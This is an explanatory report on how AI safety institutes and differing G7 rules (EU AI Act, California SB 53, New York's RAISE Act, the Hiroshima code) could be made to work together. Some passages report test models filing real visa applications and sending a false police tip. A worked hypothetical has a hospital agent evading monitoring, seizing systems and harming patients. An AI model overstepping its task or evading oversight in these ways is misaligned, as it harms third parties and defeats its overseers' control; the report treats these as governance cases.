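# How AI safety institutes help align AI principles, standards and rules across the G7

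## What AI safety institutes are and what interoperability means

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI and advises on its risks. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, and most other members of the G7 have followed. The institutes test AI models, publish guidance on how to test them, and share findings with their counterparts in other countries. Only one of them, the European Union's AI Office, can give orders to companies.

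AI safety institutes still matter to rule-making. The G7 governments broadly agree on what responsible AI looks like, but they have written quite different laws, codes and voluntary schemes. A company that offers the same model in Toronto, Tokyo and Berlin has to deal with all of them. If the institutes can agree on how to measure a model's risks, the company might have to do some of its compliance work only once.

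The G7 is an informal group of seven rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU also takes part in its meetings. The group has no founding treaty, no permanent secretariat and no power to make law. Its leaders and ministers issue joint statements and sometimes a voluntary text, such as the 2023 Hiroshima code for developers of advanced AI, and each government then decides what to do at home. The EU decides much of this for France, Germany and Italy, where its regulations apply directly.

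### The OECD AI Principles

The nearest thing the G7 has to a common statement of responsible AI comes from another organisation. The OECD, a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. All the G7 countries and the EU adhere to them. The Principles are a recommendation without legal force. Five of them concern the people and companies that build and run AI systems. Under these, AI should:

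- benefit people and the planet, through inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy;
- be transparent and explainable enough for people to understand an outcome and challenge it;
- be robust, secure and safe throughout its life;
- have someone who is accountable for its proper functioning.

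Five further recommendations for governments cover research funding, the digital infrastructure AI needs, workers' skills, international cooperation and the general policy environment. In the 2024 revision, the OECD added the word "interoperable" to the recommendation on the policy environment, so the common text now includes the idea that national AI rules should fit together.

### Principles, standards, rules and evaluations

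People who discuss AI governance often conflate four things. The OECD's point about safety is a convenient example for distinguishing them.

A *principle* is a statement of an aim, such as that AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety risks, even under foreseeable misuse. Governments with very different laws can all sign this principle, partly because it leaves open how much risk is unreasonable and who decides.

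A *technical standard* describes in detail an agreed way to do something, such as recording a test or running a risk-management process. Committees of experts write standards in bodies like the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

A *binding rule* creates a duty that an authority can enforce. The EU's AI Act is the most extensive example in the G7. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes a risk-based approach (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, now helps to enforce it.

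An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, or how it behaves. It produces a finding, such as that a model completed 12 of 20 hacking exercises. That score doesn't determine whether the model is legal unless a rule attaches a consequence to it. The score depends on *capability elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and settings. A model that fails an exercise on a single bare prompt may pass it with a code interpreter and ten attempts, so a score is hard to interpret without the settings used in the test.

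The institutes work mainly on evaluations and have some influence on standards. Legislatures and regulators make the rules, so an agreement among the institutes doesn't change what a company must do until a legislature or regulator acts on it.

### One test report, two countries

Suppose a developer hires a laboratory in country A to test whether its new model would help an amateur break into computer networks. The regulator in country A accepts the laboratory's report and the model goes on sale there, but the regulator in country B rejects the same report.

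She could have several reasons. The law in country B may require evidence about something else, such as harm to consumers. The laboratory may have made little effort to elicit the model's capabilities, in which case a low score is weak evidence of safety. She may know nothing about the laboratory. Or her country's law may let her accept reports only from domestic laboratories, however good the science is.

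*Harmonisation* would remove the problem by making the two countries' rules the same or nearly the same. One report would then satisfy both. However, at least one parliament would have to give up its own version of the law, and it may have had good reasons for that version.

*Regulatory interoperability* is the degree to which work done to satisfy one jurisdiction's rules also satisfies another's, even though the rules differ. For example, the regulator in country B might accept the laboratory's results on hacking but ask for an additional chapter on consumers. The developer would still have to write the chapter, but it would avoid paying for a second round of testing.

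*Mutual recognition* is an agreement by which one jurisdiction accepts tests or certificates issued in another. It allows a regulator to rely on a laboratory it does not know and to accept foreign reports that the law would otherwise bar. The jurisdictions do not need identical rules. Under the EU's agreements with several trading partners for ordinary products, a laboratory in the exporting country can test goods against the importing country's requirements.

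AI safety institutes can help with some of the regulator's objections. If both countries' institutes use the same test method, she can tell whether the elicitation was adequate. If they have run tests side by side, she has grounds to trust the people involved. But neither helps if the statute forbids her to accept the report.

### The national bodies

*AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 overview on the OECD's AI policy site, lists three main functions for these institutes: evaluating AI systems, doing foundational safety research, and exchanging information with other governments, companies and researchers. The G7 members have set up rather different arrangements within that outline. A dash in the table means there is no figure or no body to report.

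| G7 member | Body | Founded | Parent | Budget or staff | Legal powers | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | UK AISI | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | None of its own | Evaluates risks to national security and public safety; researches safeguards, alignment and control |
| United States | US CAISI | November 2023 | Department of Commerce, through its standards agency, NIST | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, plus a loan | None; works through voluntary agreements | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; assesses foreign models; supports voluntary standards |
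| Japan | Japan AISI | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | – | None | Writes guides to evaluation and adversarial testing; coordinates ministries |
| Canada | Canadian institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | None | Funds and conducts research on the risks of advanced AI; works on testing |
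| France | INESIA | January 2025 | Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, with the economy ministry | Draws on existing public bodies | None | Brings together national expertise in AI evaluation and security |
| Germany | German institute (DE-AISI) | Decision in June 2026, announcement in August | Digital and interior ministries | No long-term budget yet | None | Assesses advanced models' capabilities and risks; advises the federal government |
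| Italy | No institute in the international network | – | – | – | – | Two existing agencies, for cybersecurity and for digital government, apply the AI Act |
| European Union | AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Over 125 staff in 2025 | Can request information from developers and apply sanctions | Supervises general-purpose AI models; evaluates them; supports enforcement of the AI Act |

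UK AISI, now officially called the AI Security Institute, is the largest of the bodies that only do science. It is a research organisation inside a ministry, employs former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to leading models. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) attributes part of the institute's success to salaries more competitive than those in the rest of the civil service.

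The US Commerce Department created the American counterpart in the same month, at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the centre's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget. The think tank IFP arrives at roughly $15 million for fiscal 2026 by counting part of a government technology loan, and estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. US CAISI does not yet have a statute of its own, but in June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put it into law and authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

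The American task list also differs in kind from the British one. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which carries the centre's newest name, lists two duties besides the familiar work on testing and voluntary standards. Staff are to represent US interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and to help secure American dominance of international standards. A body with those instructions can still agree with its partners on how to measure a model, but it has less reason to help them turn the measurement into a rule.

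Unlike the institutes, the EU AI Office is primarily a regulator, though it contains a safety unit that does much the same work as they do. *AI Safety Institutes* notes that the Office has legally guaranteed access to models, while institutes elsewhere often depend on what companies volunteer, and that such differences in mandate can make it harder for them to share data. The Office's regulatory role could also make it the most useful member of the group for interoperability, because its own staff can use a shared test method directly in enforcement.

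### Germany and Italy

For two years Germany was the largest European economy without an institute, although it had promised at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to support creating them. Its National Security Council decided to set one up on 8 June 2026, and the government formally announced the institute on 31 August, with Berlin as its first location. Pralle and colleagues describe what exists so far as a "nucleus" within two federal agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles cybersecurity, and the Bundesnetzagentur covers safety more broadly. Invest in Berlin, a site promoting the city to business, describes the same division of labour. Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the institute is to work with international partners toward common standards.

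Most proposals in the German debate range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, close to the British figure. But in late October 2026 the federal government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's news item *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

The choice of host agencies is awkward because the institute has a purely non-regulatory mandate, while both agencies have enforcement powers. The Bundesnetzagentur coordinates supervision under the AI Act in Germany and is the market surveillance authority for product sectors that had no regulator before. Pralle and colleagues see a risk that developers will hold back, because a company that voluntarily shows the institute an unreleased model may fear that the Bundesnetzagentur will use what it learns to ask the European Commission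 for enforcement action. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing specific to one developer. Concern about losing access to models explains why most governments have kept their institutes separate from their regulators. Because of this separation, the people who understand the tests best have no say over whether a test result satisfies the law.

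Italy had announced no dedicated body when *AI Safety Institutes* was published in 2024, and no Italian institute has joined the others since. Instead, a national law of September 2025 gave the AI Act's supervisory tasks to the National Cybersecurity Agency and the Agency for Digital Italy. Italy relies on the EU's seat for joint work on evaluation.

### The Network

The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. It grew out of a statement of intent that governments issued in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, at a meeting that the US Departments of Commerce and State co-hosted, according to NIST's announcement.

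The Network has ten members. Six of them take part in the G7: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, France and the EU. The other four, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, help to shape the Network's methods but have no part in G7 decisions. Germany and Italy have no seats of their own, though both had backed the Seoul statement.

In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described themselves as technical organisations and set four priorities. They would advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results. They would also develop common best practices for testing, possibly through joint exercises, and look for shared approaches to guidance, such as how to interpret tests. Finally, they would involve countries at all levels of development by sharing information and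 tools. Each priority is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no institute has committed to sharing any particular result or running any particular test.

The Network had no standing coordinator by that title until December 2025, when members met in San Diego and the United Kingdom took on the role. In the press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the British government described the Network's purpose as building "internationally recognised approaches" to measuring what advanced AI can do. US CAISI, by contrast, takes part to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Both descriptions are compatible with shared test methods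 but include no promise to bring national laws closer together.

### From technical agreement to workable rules

In the mission statement, the members also expressed a larger hope, that a common technical understanding would support the adoption of "interoperable principles and best practices". This can be extended to the claim that technical agreement can make differing rules workable together without any country giving up its own. That claim is why the institutes are of interest to anyone who has to comply with several countries' rules.

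For AI safety institutes to help align principles, standards and rules across the G7, several things have to happen in order, and the institutes control only the start. First, they agree on how to run and report a test, which makes results from different countries comparable. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the AI Security Institute expects this benefit from the Network's first guidance document, completed around the Network's meeting in Seoul that year. Regulators or standards bodies then adopt the shared method. Finally, a developer submits the same evidence to more than one authority, and each accepts at least part of it.

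Interoperability could plausibly work in some areas. Some laws and policies, for example, apply special duties to a model depending on how much computing power was used to train it. *AI Safety Institutes* suggests that the institutes could define compatible thresholds. A developer would then know from a single calculation whether it falls under the rules of several countries, even if the duties differ considerably.

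Regulators can agree on a model's test results and still disagree about what level of risk is acceptable, which better science will not resolve. For example, two regulators may accept the same report that a model completed 12 of 20 hacking exercises, but one permits its release while the other forbids it because it considers 12 too many. Accepting the same report improves interoperability by sparing the developer a second test, but the developer still cannot sell the model in both countries.

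The most direct evidence on the claim comes from the last steps in the sequence, when a regulator accepts an evaluation from abroad, a standards body adopts an institute's method, or a developer uses the same documents for two filings. A joint publication by the institutes is weaker evidence because it shows that the people who run the tests agree, but not what the people who enforce the rules will do with it.

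## How AI rules differ across the G7

Only part of the G7 has binding safety rules written for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act covers France, Germany and Italy. In the United States, California has had a law since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the federal government relies on pledges and demands. Japan has a short statute without penalties. The UK and Canada have no AI statute for frontier models, so developers there work under voluntary commitments and general law.

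### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information about it to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, though it can argue that its model is an exception. Under Article 55 it must then:

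- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art";
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- keep the model and its infrastructure secure.

Article 55 doesn't name specific tests, but a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 supplies much of the missing detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to make a serious effort to draw out each model's full capabilities during testing. They agree to bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. Companies send the AI Office a full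 report on each model, but they publish at most a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but it must then show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act. Harmonised standards, which carry a legal presumption of compliance, could eventually replace the code as a way to show this.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

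The changes to the EU AI Act negotiated in 2026 mostly concern parts other than its rules for frontier models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay these duties until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as toys, with no similar delay for developers of frontier models.

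### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls under the EU's systemic-risk rules but not California's law. Most of the California law's duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

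SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not prescribe any tests, but a large developer that breaks its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

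The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), if someone is hurt or killed as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
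- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. New York still has a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours, and higher penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Because New York adopted most of California's definitions, developers can use one set of documents to meet much of what both states require.

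### The federal attempts to override state law

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers tried again that November with language aimed at the enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can lead to lawsuits and put conditions on some federal money, but it can't repeal a state law.

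The most substantial bipartisan proposal since then is a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Those laws seem to include SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both regulate the companies that develop models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

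None of this had displaced the two state laws by early December 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and closer ties with Europe are now possible. For now, developers have to plan for both the state laws and any new federal rules.

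### The federal reporting demand of October 2026

The United States has added much to its AI policy since September 2026, all without legislation. On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

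Ten days later, Anthropic told the government about a model that had filed real visa applications during testing. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

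The leaders of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded on 9 October that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called the process "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it left the consequences of non-compliance unclear. The statement cited no statute and defined neither "incident" nor "immediately". It is hard to identify a legal rule in it, and it is best understood as a demand backed by political pressure. That pressure may be enough for companies that depend on the government's goodwill.

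The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In November, task force officials recommended that agencies ease liability to encourage companies to disclose more (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

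According to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of that month. The accord now sets deadlines for its signatories, who agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

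### Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, is mainly meant to encourage AI research and use. Companies have a general duty to cooperate with government measures. The government writes guidelines in line with international norms, studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. The Act has no compute threshold, required tests or fines.

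The UK has left AI mostly to its existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, which apply their own laws to it. Successive governments have discussed a law for the most powerful models but have not passed one. Canada came closer to passing a law, but its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed with all other pending government bills when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Canada still has a voluntary code from 2023 for advanced generative AI. Companies that sign it promise to test their systems before release and to keep a database of incidents reported afterwards.

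All three governments also support the G7's voluntary Hiroshima code. The code gives developers some idea of what these governments expect, but it doesn't make developers answerable to any authority.

### The rules compared

The table covers the rules specific to advanced AI. General laws on privacy, cybersecurity and product liability apply on top.

| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Testing | Publication | Incident deadline | Penalties |
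|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (France, Germany, Italy) | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | State-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing; outside evaluators under the code | Summary of training data; limited safety summaries under the code | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California | Frontier developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | No set test; large developers must follow their own framework | Safety framework; report with each new frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation |
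| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, same thresholds as California | No set test | Safety framework and model reports | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal government | Six companies under the accord; all AI companies under the October demand | External auditor, with no published test | Roadmap for technical safety controls | "Immediately" | None stated |
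| Japan | Businesses that develop or use AI | None required | None required | None | None |
| United Kingdom | No frontier-model statute | Voluntary | Voluntary | None specific to AI | None specific to AI |
| Canada | Signatories of the 2023 code | Voluntary | Voluntary | None specific to AI | None |

### One incident across the G7

Suppose a California developer with revenue well above $500 million offers the same model in every G7 country. It trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and has signed the EU code and the White House accord. A hospital in Lyon uses the model as an agent to maintain its computers. The agent gets around the developer's monitoring, takes over systems outside its task and shuts down part of the hospital's network. Two patients suffer serious harm because their treatment is interrupted.

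The developer learns of the model's role at nine in the morning on Monday, 11 January 2027. Under the rules as they stood in early December 2026, its calendar would look like this:

| Recipient | Latest time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Immediately | No set form |
| A suitable authority, such as the police (California's rule) | 12 January, 9 a.m., if there is still an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Details of the incident, as far as appropriate and lawful |
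| EU AI Office and, where appropriate, French authorities | 13 January if the outage is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 16 January if it is a serious cybersecurity breach; 26 January for the harm to patients alone | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model, evidence of its role, response so far, advice to authorities |
| New York State | 14 January, 9 a.m. | Date, why the event qualifies, short plain description |
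| California Office of Emergency Services | 26 January | Date, why the event qualifies, short plain description, whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model |
| Japan, UK, Canada | No fixed date | No AI-specific report required |

The European row has three dates because the code sets the deadline by type of harm. On the first day the developer probably won't know whether the damage to the network is irreversible, so a cautious lawyer would aim to report by 13 January. If a patient died, the developer would have ten days to report the death. The EU also requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

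The company could send every recipient the same factual account, covering when the incident began, which version of the model was involved, what the agent did, who was hurt and how the company responded. The short description for New York could go to California almost unchanged. For the EU, the company would have to explain separately why the event qualifies, since that depends on the kind of harm under European law and mainly on how the harm came about under the American states' laws. Because EU rules are harmonised, one report to the AI Office also covers Germany and Italy if the incident spreads there.

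The root-cause analysis is expensive to produce and could probably be reused too. The EU code requires one, and so does the federal guidance that followed the visa incident. NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It lists ten voluntary practices, including collecting evidence and notifying affected parties and the government. Hoefer adds that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs and a report on lessons learned, and provides channels for sharing information with all three agencies.

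Legal risk may prevent some of this reuse. Hoefer points out that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps people trying to prevent the next accident. A company that expects a lawsuit in one country may send each authority only what that authority can demand, even if a fuller shared report would be less work to write.

If the hospital were in Toronto, the same Californian deadline would apply, because the state's definition of an incident does not require anyone in California to be hurt. Canada would have no AI-specific right to a report, even though the patients would be there.

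The definitions overlap less for milder incidents. Anthropic's visa applications hurt nobody, so they would probably not count as a serious incident in the EU or a critical safety incident in California. But they resemble what the federal guidance calls a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not outsiders are affected. If an attacker had tricked the agent in Lyon with hidden instructions, the harm to the patients would still count in the EU, but the federal guidance would not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident, because an adversary had directed them.

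The deadlines all start when the company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time. Another of Anthropic's test models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer notes that the company detected it only in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have shortened the delay between detecting the tip and telling the police, but not the two months before detection.

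### Where the institutes enter the rules

AI safety institutes have few formal roles in these texts. Most of the openings are indirect.

- The AI Act names the AI Office, which represents the EU in the Network. The Office receives incident reports, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. INESIA and the German institute have no role by name.
- Article 55's reference to state-of-the-art protocols leaves room for the institutes' methods. If the Network's members agree on how to run a cyber evaluation, the AI Office can treat departures from that method as something a developer has to explain. Article 56 also tells the Office to take "international approaches" into account when it encourages codes of practice.
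- The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives NIST, including US CAISI, the job of working with industry to bring AI into standards for incident response. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, quoted this assignment at a NIST workshop in May 2026. US CAISI then became one of the three authors of the October guidance.
- SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. It names no institute, but standards that draw on the institutes' work would qualify.
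- SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own incident reports, if the federal requirements are equivalent or stricter.
- Japan's AI Promotion Act provides for government guidelines, to which Japan AISI can contribute its technical guides.
- In the UK and Canada, no frontier-model statute exists that could refer to an institute. UK AISI and the Canadian institute work through agreements with companies.

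California's provision on federal guidance is the most promising of these for interoperability because it would let one report satisfy two governments without any change in the law. It could also plausibly give US CAISI's work legal effect. The October guidance would be an awkward first candidate because it is voluntary and its definition of a control incident only partly overlaps with California's four kinds of event. A later version with a fixed deadline and a severity scale might be more suitable.

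That later version may come. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists future work on updated incident-response guidelines, information sharing and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

Secrecy could make it harder to align AI rules across the G7. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but decided not to release it publicly. Officials in Brussels or Tokyo can't easily accept the results of tests done under a framework they have not seen, and California can't publicly hold a company to it.

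### Which differences better measurement could narrow

Some of the differences between these rules come from factual uncertainty. Governments use training compute as a threshold because they can't yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably enough to put them in a statute. With better measurements, the EU and California could base their rules on what a model can do, such as carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help, and might then cover nearly the same models. Until then, the institutes could agree on how to count compute, including compute used for later fine-tuning.

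Incident reporting is another good opportunity for alignment. The October guidance lists severity scores as an area for future work. If several governments used the same severity scale and basic fields, a company could file one core report and attach the legal explanation each authority needs. Governments could also compare how often particular controls fail, which is hard while one country counts near-misses and another counts only injuries. For testing, "state of the art" in the AI Act and a company's own promises in California could both refer to one well-described elicitation method.

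Other differences would remain even if measurement were perfect. California exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its requirements because legislators wanted to spare smaller firms, though a small company's model may be just as dangerous. Unlike the American states, the EU counts violations of fundamental-rights law as serious incidents. The gap between a fine of €600 million and one of $1 million reflects different views of how much pressure the state should put on an important industry, as do Japan's decision to have no fines and the US federal government's preference for a voluntary accord.

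Deadlines for reporting AI incidents depend on both evidence and a government's priorities. Experience with real incidents could show how much a company usually knows after two days or after 15, and so whether a very early report contains anything useful. Even with that evidence, a government that cares most about warning the public will choose a shorter deadline than one that cares most about accuracy.

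## The Hiroshima code of conduct and its reporting framework

The Hiroshima code is the G7's main attempt to turn its shared principles into steps companies can act on. It is a voluntary list of eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Since February 2025, developers in different countries have been able to report publicly on how they apply the code by answering the same OECD questionnaire. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check whether they are true.

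### From principles to actions

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and used it to start the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October that year, the G7 leaders endorsed two texts for developers of advanced AI: a short set of guiding principles and the longer code. Both have the same eleven headings, and the code adds practical detail under each. In brief, developers should:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before release;
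2. find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
3. publish what their systems can and can't do, and which uses are appropriate;
4. share information and report incidents to other developers, governments, civil society and researchers;
5. adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks;
6. invest in security, including against insiders;
7. help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks;
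8. prioritise research on safety and on risks to society;
9. prioritise AI that addresses global problems, such as climate change and disease;
10. help to develop and adopt international technical standards;
11. protect personal data and intellectual property.

Action 1 shows how the code adds detail to the OECD AI Principles, which call for AI that is robust, secure and safe. Under action 1, developers should combine their own tests with independent external ones and look for particular dangers, including help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. But the code does not specify which tests to use or what result counts as a pass, so two developers can both follow action 1 in quite different ways.

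At first, the G7 had no way to tell who was following the code. In 2024, during Italy's presidency, it asked the OECD to find ways to monitor the code's voluntary use, in line with a ministerial declaration adopted in Trento that March, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that year, and the OECD opened the final version in February 2025.

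### What a developer submits

The OECD's original form, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions, most with an open text box. Its current form, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups. Both have the same seven sections, each linked to certain actions in the code.

| Section | Actions in the code | Questions, 2025 | Questions, version 2.0 | Example from version 2.0 |
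|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 | Methods for finding risks before and after release |
| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 | Security measures during testing |
| Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 | Whether the organisation publishes its evaluation results |
| Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 | Who is accountable for decisions about AI risk |
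| Content authentication | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 | How users learn that they are dealing with an AI system |
| Research and investment | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 | Areas of safety research that the organisation supports |
| Human and global interests | 9 | 4 | 2 | Support for digital literacy |

The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimated that the original form would take three to four hours to complete, depending on how easily a company could gather the information. A company could describe its existing practices in that time, but not run new tests.

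The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge and submits them online. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, OECD staff then check that the submitter is based in an eligible country, that every question has an answer and that the links work. They can ask for supporting information, which stays private, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD publishes the answers in full and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process. The listing is not an endorsement or a certificate of compliance with the code.

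The OECD can remove an organisation from the list if it has not reported for more than a year, has knowingly given false information or has acted contrary to its report. This is the framework's only sanction. Since OECD staff don't check the substance of the reports, a journalist, researcher or former employee would probably have to discover a false answer first.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) said it wanted a simpler form that would attract more small and medium-sized companies.

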